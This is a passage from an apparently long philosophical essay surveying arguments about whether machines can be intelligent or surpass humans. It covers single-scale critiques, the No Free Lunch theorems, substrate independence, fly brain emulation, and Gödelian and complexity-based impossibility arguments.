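Maudlin also argued that a system's origin is evidence about its intelligence. We understand intelligence first from our own case, he wrote, and attribute it to others when we think they do something similar to what we do. When a person answers well without a phone, we can reasonably assume that a normal human brain produced the answer. He compared this to judging whether an item in a grocery store was grown, which usually takes only a quick look, unless we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Likewise, good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from an engineered computer. Maudlin would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

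This makes life a clue to intelligence, not part of its definition. The point is fair, and it explains why asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person isn't necessarily prejudice. But other evidence can outweigh a system's origin. Just as a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open, researchers can study how a model reaches its answers or test it on problems written after its training. Maudlin told another commenter that good output alone would never persuade him that a machine is intelligent, because intelligence requires a process suitably similar to ours. He also admitted that we don't understand our own process. Until we do, it will be hard to show that a machine's process is too different.

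### An organism's point of view

The philosopher Tim Crane, who also rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, thinks that only an organism with a point of view can have a mind. Arnold summarised his argument in an interview, and Crane accepted the summary (Arnold, 2026, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*). A model such as Claude may answer hundreds of thousands of people at once. If one person produced all that text, we would suspect some sort of breakdown. Crane concludes that such a system cannot have a single perspective on the world, and so cannot have a mind.

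The number of users is a weak reason, because each conversation might have its own perspective, and an engineer could run a model for just one person. Some animals may not have a single point of view either, given how independently an octopus's arms can act. Crane could still insist that only an organism can have a mind, but he would need another argument. His conclusion is also about minds, so it leaves open whether something without a mind could do everything a capacity definition lists.

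*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) objected to calling AI "superhuman". Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She distinguished being faster or more accurate than humans from being more than human, and described an AI tool as "dark inside".

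Her objection is a good one against anyone who infers that a system is a greater being than a human because it solves problems better. It does not affect Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns only cognitive performance. Some of the abilities Vallor mentioned are also partly matters of performance. A system could notice that someone is upset, or give good moral advice, without feeling anything. If it did this better than any human, it would surpass us in that skill even though it lacked the feeling.

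The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. In his view, an AI system can interact with its surroundings, adapt and succeed at its tasks without understanding anything. Someone who defines intelligence as a capacity might agree with Floridi about everything the system does and that it lacks understanding. By Chalmers's test, they would then disagree only about the word "intelligence".

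### Withholding the word

Chalmers argued that refusing to call a machine intelligent does not change what it does. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists could be "not truly intelligent" on some definitions, but its effects would still be enormous. They therefore use "intelligence" to refer to a system's capabilities, whatever processes produce them.

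This reply leaves open whether Searle, Crane and the Vatican are right about what intelligence is. It supports the conclusion that machines may surpass us in ability, but not that they understand anything or have minds. The word "intelligent" can also matter apart from a machine's effects, for example if people take it to mean that the machine can bear moral responsibility, which the Vatican reserves for humans.

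The reply also assumes that a machine can have the abilities without life or understanding. If original research required understanding, for example, and no machine could understand, then no machine could do that research or have the effects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The dispute would then be about what machines can do, not just about the meaning of "intelligence".

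## The view that there is no single scale of intelligence

Some critics accept that machines can be intelligent but deny that "more intelligent than humans" has a clear meaning. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) asked readers to imagine ranking eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has a measurement that produces such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than us at most other things. Kelly expected AI systems to differ from us in the same way, rather than rank above us on a single scale.

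He also predicted that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do. He pointed out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outrun and outlift people, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. The prediction is clear, and a machine that did everything better than we do would refute it. It would be natural to call such a machine "smarter than humans", so the phrase is not meaningless.

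### The trouble with weights

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. Measuring this with one number requires a model that sorts tasks into types, weights each type and combines the scores. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

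Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that "human-level" is a poor mark for a scale, partly because people keep moving it. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. The mark also favours our own species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard. Human plans also fail in most of the universe, including the deep sea and interstellar space.

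Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a *strange intelligence*, meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. An image classifier may label thousands of pictures correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Such a mistake would seem to put the system far below us on a single scale, but it doesn't show that the system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that humans lack it. Similarly, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities.

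This is good advice about testing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours, but their argument for this is weaker. An abacus and an electronic calculator work in completely different ways, but that doesn't make the abacus better at any kind of sum.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said we are terrible at chess because we can't remember enough possible sequences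 of moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines in this sense. He found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

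LeCun and three colleagues answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubted that brains are approximately universal, but argued that even if they are, real people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The number of possible problems is enormous. Just ten yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different rules for assigning a yes or no to every combination. LeCun and his colleagues think we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. They wrote that we call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because we compare him with other people, even though it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

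Hassabis's point about Turing machines is not enough to support his conclusion. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been universal in the same sense, given enough storage, and nobody would call it as intelligent as a person. People differ from such a machine in how much they can learn in one lifetime with the memory they have, so the limits that Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise do matter. But failing at most possible problems is not much of a weakness, because nearly all of those 10³⁰⁸ rules are arbitrary lists of 1,024 answers with no pattern to learn.

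Without the word "general", the two sides would agree on a lot. Both think that people can learn an impressive range of skills and that no finite mind is equally good at everything. They still disagree about whether AI developers should aim for one broad system or many specialised ones, which is a real engineering question.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appealed to the *No Free Lunch theorems*, a family of mathematical results from the 1990s. According to one of them, if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of learning from examples have the same average success on cases outside those examples.

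Suppose two forecasters know that Monday and Tuesday were dry, and have to predict Wednesday and Thursday. Stay predicts that both days will be dry like the earlier ones, and Switch predicts rain on both. There are four possible outcomes:

| Wednesday and Thursday | Stay's correct predictions | Switch's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| dry, dry | 2 | 0 |
| dry, rain | 1 | 1 |
| rain, dry | 1 | 1 |
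| rain, rain | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

Both forecasters are right half the time. A forecaster who predicted one dry day and one wet one would also average one correct prediction in two, as would a superintelligence, because any prediction is right in half of the possible outcomes and wrong in the rest.

The averages are equal only because the four outcomes are treated as equally likely, which means that two dry days don't help predict the next two. Where weather tends to last, "dry, dry" might have a probability of 70% and the other outcomes 10% each. Stay would then average 1.6 correct predictions out of 2, and Switch 0.4.

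David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, did not think that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he described the equal weighting as a tool for proving things about other cases. He also warned that pointing out that the real world has structure isn't enough, because a method has to fit the particular structure. For example, Switch would do better than Stay in a place where rain usually followed two dry days.

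A related theorem covers *optimisation*, the search for the best of many options. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss a sharper version, in which all search methods are equally good on average exactly when two conditions hold. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the values in any problem must produce another problem in the set. They conclude that the kinds of problem people work on in practice are unlikely to meet the second condition. A hiker can usually find the bottom of a valley by walking downhill, because nearby points have similar heights. If someone shuffled the heights, walking downhill would be no better than wandering at random.

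Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real problems share a lot of structure. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits, whereas real data sets can often be compressed a great deal. In one experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the numbers as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. The researchers concluded that a single flexible learner that prefers simple patterns can do well in many unrelated fields.

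The theorems therefore give no reason to think that people will keep an advantage over machines. They apply to human learners too, and if every possible problem counted equally, a person would do no better than random guessing. They also don't undermine Legg and Hutter's measure, which Goldfeder and colleagues rejected as infeasible because it covers all computable environments. The measure gives some environments more weight than others, and a high score doesn't require success in all of them.

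Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument for specialisation that doesn't depend on these theorems. With fixed resources, a system that concentrates on one task will usually beat one that spreads its effort over many. Kelly made the same point with a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. This is a good reason to expect the best protein-folding program to be a specialist. It doesn't rule out a broad machine surpassing humans, because such a machine need not be limited to the resources of a brain. With 100 times a specialist's resources, it could devote as much to each of 100 tasks as the specialist devotes to one. Engineers can also combine specialists into one larger system, as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend where a job calls for it.

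### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI with a goal they call *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition, but object to his calling human intelligence general and using it as the benchmark.

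Even if intelligence is measured by learning speed, someone still has to decide how much each kind of learning counts, since one system may learn languages faster and another may learn games faster. Goldfeder and colleagues also left open what makes a task useful, and suggested that economic value or social agreement might determine this.

Their definition supports the case for machine superiority more than their criticism of AGI might suggest. A system that could learn to beat us at any human task would surpass us in an obvious sense, and they described it without using a single scale. LeCun has said much the same elsewhere. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed that he denied there was any such thing as AGI but accepted that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". SAI does not require a system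 to have mastered every task at once, so one copy might be very good at folding proteins and very bad at doing laundry, but its owners could train other copies for the other tasks.

### Superintelligence and superpowers

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends IQ and g as ways to compare people, but thinks they are irrelevant to AI. He explained why in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compared g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but an engineer learns nothing from this about how to build a "supervehicle". He added that if superintelligence just meant a huge IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

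He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine a being that can fly and has enormous strength and X-ray vision, but no single property called "superpower" produces all three. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, using different technologies for each.

Aaronson asked Pinker what would happen once devices could do everything important much better than we can. Pinker repeated that superintelligence doesn't correspond to any single thing in the world. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic, told about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums, might reasonably ask why anyone would expect a single device to do such different things. Pinker also objected that surpassing people at even one task can be extremely hard. He gave the example of driving, where he thought AI was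 still years if not decades away from surpassing people. Aaronson took this as a disagreement about timing.

Pinker is right that nobody can build a superintelligence by extending the g factor, which only describes differences within a group of test-takers. But Aaronson's scenario doesn't depend on g, or on any single source of ability. A machine could surpass us with a hundred unrelated skills. Pinker's comparison is a stronger argument against expecting one breakthrough to produce all of those skills at once.

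### Intelligence as a form of praise

Tim Crane, who thinks only an organism can have a mind, has a different reason for rejecting the scale. In his interview with Arnold, he said that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". We use it to judge how well someone performs a cognitive task, and that judgement depends on context. Someone who reasons badly about mathematics may understand other people well, and we call that intelligent too. Crane thinks intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and that no scale runs from a bacterium at the bottom to David Chalmers at the top. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

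That last step is unjustified. "Good cook" is also an evaluative phrase, and nobody can rank all cooks, but if Maria makes every dish better than her brother does, she is a better cook. Crane agrees that people have real cognitive capacities that we can study. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence compares performance across cognitive domains, so it does not require intelligence to have a hidden nature.

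### Are language models the right kind of thing to compare?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and three co-authors think that comparing the intelligence of people and language models is a mistake, much like comparing a person's intelligence with a library's. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but it is not an intelligent agent. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four, repeated in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that regarding large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error.

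The comparison with print and markets is useful for thinking about how AI might change society, but it has become less convincing as an argument that language models are not intelligent agents. Farrell and colleagues wrote that intelligent agents act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in and design new goals. GPT-6 Astra did at least the first three when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. In October 2026, LeCun still held that current AI mostly replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, as Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*.

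Farrell and colleagues also accepted that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an intelligent agent, because human brains have them. Their objection therefore concerns one kind of AI and leaves open whether some other machine could surpass us.

### Better at everything, without a scale

Kelly's list of animals suggests that intelligence has no *total order*, an ordering in which we can rank any two things. We can still rank some pairs. Perhaps nobody can say whether a parrot is more intelligent than an octopus, but both can solve more kinds of problems than a clam can.

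The computer scientist Stuart Russell used this kind of comparison to answer Kelly. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), pointed out that a machine could exceed human capabilities in all relevant dimensions of intelligence. It would then be smarter than a human even by Kelly's strict standards. Decision theorists call this relation *dominance*: one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Machine A in this invented example dominates the human:

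| Ability | Human | Machine A |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 90 |
| Writing | 60 | 75 |
| Planning | 50 | 80 |
| Understanding people | 70 | 72 |

Machine A gets the higher total whatever weight each ability is given, as long as every weight is above zero. Its lead would differ in size between Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y, but it would be ahead under both. Knowing which of the two machines is better at each ability is enough, so the scores don't need a common unit, and nobody has to decide how many points of planning are worth one point of writing.

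Dominance does depend on the list of abilities. If someone added echolocation, neither the human nor the machine would dominate a bat. Someone could also divide "understanding people" into understanding adults and understanding toddlers, and find that the human is still better with toddlers. The more finely we divide abilities, the more likely it is that humans will be ahead somewhere. It would be unreasonable to say that a machine had failed to surpass us because it was slightly worse at guessing what toddlers want, but reaching that conclusion requires a judgement about which abilities matter.

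Machine B does not dominate the human, because it is clearly worse at understanding people:

| Ability | Human | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 90 |
| Writing | 60 | 75 |
| Planning | 50 | 80 |
| Understanding people | 70 | 50 |

With equal weights, Machine B averages 73.75 and the human 55. The human can score higher only if understanding people gets more than three sevenths (about 43%) of the total weight. Even then, most of the remaining weight has to go to writing, where Machine B's lead is smallest. Someone who thinks no single ability should count for more than 40% can therefore call Machine B more intelligent without choosing exact weights. Machine B also ranks higher if the scores are multiplied, which lowers the result more for a weak score than averaging does.

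This argument is less secure than the argument from dominance because it depends on the units. If a different test of understanding people gave the human a lead of 60 points instead of 20, the human could win with a little over 20% of the weight on that ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could say that neither test has the correct unit. Most reasonable choices of units and weights will still give the same answer when a machine's advantages are large and its weaknesses few. But if its advantages and weaknesses are evenly balanced, there may be no answer to whether the machine or the human is more intelligent, and the critics of the scale are right about those cases.

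Russell thought that a machine wouldn't need to be better than us at every ability to refute Kelly. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has not helped them much. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* They agree that intelligence isn't one quantity that grows as researchers add computing power, and they expect artificial minds to have limits and bottlenecks. But they point out that human intelligence has many limitations too, and it still put people on the moon. A large gap between human and machine abilities could therefore open up even if nobody could express it as a single number.

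## Does intelligence depend on what the thinker is made of?

A machine can surpass us in an ability only if that ability can exist outside living tissue. *Substrate independence* is the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. This is plainly true of addition, since a clerk, an abacus and a pocket calculator can all add. It is much less obvious that it holds for everything a human brain does.

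People often confuse this claim with two others. One is about whether we could build an intelligent machine in practice, since silicon might be able to do whatever a brain does, but only in a computer too big for anyone to build. The other is about consciousness, since a machine might have every human ability and feel nothing. An argument can support one of these claims and leave the others open, and several well-known objections to machine intelligence are about whether we could build it in practice.

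### From octopuses to computers

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for *multiple realizability*, the claim that the same mental state or function can occur in physically different systems. The usual example is pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains. If pain were just a particular state of the human brain, an octopus could not feel it, because its nervous system is so different from ours. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some mental states have different physical bases in different creatures. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) quotes and disputes this claim.

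The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several critics who doubt that multiple realizability is as common as Putnam supposed. Two of them, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, objected that he described pain loosely and brains in detail. Human and octopus brains have a lot in common if we describe them just as loosely, and human and octopus pain probably differs if we describe it in detail. Octopuses and humans also think with living nerve cells, so even a perfect match between their minds would not show that silicon could think.

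The case for computers therefore relies on simulation:

1. The brain produces intelligent behaviour through physical processes. (Assumption.)
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as closely as anyone likes. (Assumption, known as the *physical Church–Turing thesis*.)
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, connected to a suitable body, would behave about as intelligently as a person. (Assumption, though a modest one if the first two are true.)
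4. Intelligence is a capacity, so whatever behaves this intelligently in all circumstances is this intelligent. (Definition.)
5. Therefore a computer could be as intelligent as a person. (Conclusion.)

According to the ordinary Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a clerk could do by following rules. In the physical version, a Turing machine can simulate any process in nature. Mathematics alone can't prove the physical version, because it is a claim about the world, but nobody has found a process that violates it. It also sets no limit on the time or memory a simulation might need. A full description of 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

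No simulation would match a brain perfectly, and small errors would grow until the simulated person made different choices from the original. This only slightly weakens the argument. You would also have made different choices today if you had slept badly, but you would probably have been about as intelligent.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argued that some imitations are the real thing, particularly when the original process handles information. This answers the common objection that a simulated brain should not think, since a simulated storm makes nothing wet. A simulated calculator really does add, and intelligence, if it is a capacity, is more like addition than rain.

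### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gave a more ambitious version in 2010, because he wanted to show that human-level AI will exist and not merely that it could. His *emulation argument* has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He concluded that AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, will exist within centuries unless a "defeater", such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI, stops people from using their abilities.

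By "machine" Chalmers meant a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be one, and he saw no good reason to make an exception for the brain. He supported the claim that we will be able to emulate the brain by appealing to the idea behind the physical Church–Turing thesis and to the steady progress of biology and computing. The thesis supports only the possibility of emulation, so the claim that we will manage it "before long" depends entirely on progress. The last premise follows from his definitions, because he defined an emulation as reproducing a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour and measured intelligence by behaviour.

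Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that something nonphysical affects what the brain does and that no machine could reproduce it. He found little evidence for this but did not consider the matter entirely settled.

His *evolutionary argument* has two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

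The conclusion is again that there will be AI unless something prevents it. Evolution had no foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Chalmers acknowledged the possible objection that evolution needed a miracle, enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. The objection about luck is hard to dismiss. Intelligent beings always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if it failed on a trillion others, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

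The evolutionary argument also gives less support to the idea of intelligence in silicon than it may seem to, because evolution made intelligence out of cells. If people did the same by growing an artificial brain from cells, Chalmers's conclusion would be true, but intelligence might still depend on biological material.

### Flies in computers

Brain emulation would test the simulation argument directly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event or report that it could not.

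The most advanced work on whole adult brains is on the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of its brain with more than 125,000 neurons. They took the connections from a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many *synapses*, or contact points. Each simulated neuron is very simple. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, which leaks back to a resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and signals other neurons. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of these predictions.

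Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, added the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. They put the resulting network of 172,433 neurons in a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources in nine arenas. It reached 18% after they shuffled the connections, giving each neuron different partners but the same number of connections. This looks like strong evidence that the wiring alone can guide a fly to its food.

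But the simulated body also contained a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand. The rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the fly accordingly. The network supplied a number for how attractive the odour was, which set the strength and direction of the turn. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and then kept this number constant, so that the network no longer affected it. The table shows how many of the 32 sources the rebuilt fly reached on average:

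| Network | Attraction from the network | Constant attraction |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled connections | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Without the main centre for learning about odours | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With constant attraction, the damaged networks did about as well as the intact one. When Muñoz Arias switched off the rule instead, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, the same as a fly that wandered at random. The wiring signalled that the odour was good, but the handwritten rule steered the fly. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged that their results did not show that the network computed the turn.

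Muñoz Arias also simulated two whole fly nervous systems, a female one with 155,858 neurons and a male one with 166,700, to see what the wiring could do unaided. (The female map is the one Minnick and colleagues used, with a stricter rule for including cells.) Both flies extended their mouthparts when they tasted sugar, and both resisted when something pushed a leg joint. The male network also sent a take-off signal when a dark disc loomed. Neither could stand up, coordinate six legs or fly without an added controller.

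These failures are weak evidence against simulation, because the models leave out a lot that scientists already know about. Minnick and colleagues found that, in their model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump did not activate the jumping muscle's neuron. In a real fly an electrical junction joins the two, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a connection by hand, the signal got through. The maps also lack the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which of these details a faithful emulation needs.

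Training can hide such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, a paper from February 2026, describes a controller that uses the fly's connectome as its architecture and can move the whole body. But Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which a worm's connectome also made a simulated fly walk realistically, after researchers trained a decoder to translate between the two. A trained system's ability to walk is therefore poor evidence that its wiring works as it does in the animal.

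Mapping a human brain is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and large mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Researchers have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and had no map of anyone's actual connections.

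### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match the human mind, and Penrose later developed a related argument. Both rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In simplified form, the reasoning is:

1. Take any machine that proves statements of arithmetic by fixed rules and never proves anything false.
2. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement that amounts to "this machine will never prove this statement".
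3. If the machine proved it, the statement would be false, and the machine never proves anything false. So the machine never proves it, and the statement is true.
4. A human can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true.
5. A human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine we chose.

The weak point is the claim that a human can see that the statement is true. We know that it is true only if we know that the machine never proves anything false, and nobody could be sure of that for a machine as complicated as a simulated brain. We can prove only that the statement is true *if* the machine makes no mistakes, and the machine can prove that as well. People make mistakes in arithmetic, so the theorem may not apply to a machine that reasons as we do.

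Humans seem to have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. That doesn't make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would give humans an advantage with only one peculiar kind of statement, and a machine could still be better at the rest of mathematics.

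Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued that human thinking does not consist of applying rules to symbols. Chalmers pointed out that, even if Dreyfus was right, people could build a machine that works in some other way, such as an artificial neural network. Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so Dreyfus's objection now has little force.

### The chemistry of a neuron

If surgeons replaced one of your neurons with a chip that responded to every input exactly as the neuron did, and then replaced the others one by one, your whole brain would eventually be silicon. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar case in 1980 and thought that your speech would probably not change. Many people take this to show that the material does not matter.

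Cao doubts that such a chip is possible. It would have to do far more than pass on electrical pulses, because neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue, and to chemicals from neighbouring cells called astrocytes. Neurons also keep changing how they respond, and they use ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as a signal. In Cao's view, the brain's metabolism and its information processing are so closely linked that very few materials could do both jobs. A part that did everything a neuron does, at the right speed, might have to be very similar to one.

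One could try to simulate all this chemistry in software instead. Cao replies that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. Even if a computer could simulate a whole brain in theory, the universe might not contain enough time and space to do it. This is a serious objection to emulating a brain molecule by molecule, but it would matter much less if a coarser model were enough. The fly experiments suggest that a very coarse model can reproduce some functions, such as the feeding response.

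Cao's argument does not rule out machine intelligence if intelligence is defined as a capacity. Cao observes that an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it, but that the processes behind it may differ. That is a good reply to anyone who infers from a chatbot's answers that it has human mental states, but a capacity definition depends only on the answers. Cao was also agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing narrow abilities in other materials; the doubts were about reproducing a person's mental life as a whole. Language models now have much broader abilities than the examples Cao had in mind, without any of this chemistry.

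### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible. As Rapaport sets it out, their argument has three main premises:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model that accurately predicts a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.

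Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They say it is mathematically impossible, and give the *halting problem* as an example of this kind of impossibility. Turing's work implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport objects that they offer no comparable proof. They show that existing mathematics can't model complex systems well, and appeal to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a breakthrough. But modeling these systems isn't impossible just because we don't know how to do it.

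He also doubts that a machine would need an accurate prediction of a brain. People cope with a complicated world using incomplete knowledge, and they make mistakes. A self-driving car doesn't have to be perfect to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an approximate model will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. This is a problem for forecasting, but a simulated brain wouldn't have to forecast what a particular person will do. It would only have to behave like some intelligent person, just as a weather model can produce a year of realistic weather without being able to predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today.

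The weakest of the three premises is that emulating a brain is the only way to build AGI. Most AI researchers have never tried to copy a brain, and language models do not emulate one. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Machines still sometimes misunderstand people, but they now converse well enough that their claim is a poor reason to think AGI is impossible.

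### Learning to act like a human from examples

Another impossibility argument is about learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they formally prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is *intractable* if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could keep up. Their argument is therefore about computing time, and van Rooij told ScienceBlog that being possible in principle "isn't enough to make it actually doable".

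They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it, and she can use any machine learning method. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that acts appropriately more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible actions are appropriate, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and her program has to beat that by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complicated. The result sounds powerful because this standard is so low.

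The proof connects her task to a problem that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, each example has a yes-or-no label. Either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that worked on all data, we could give it these examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

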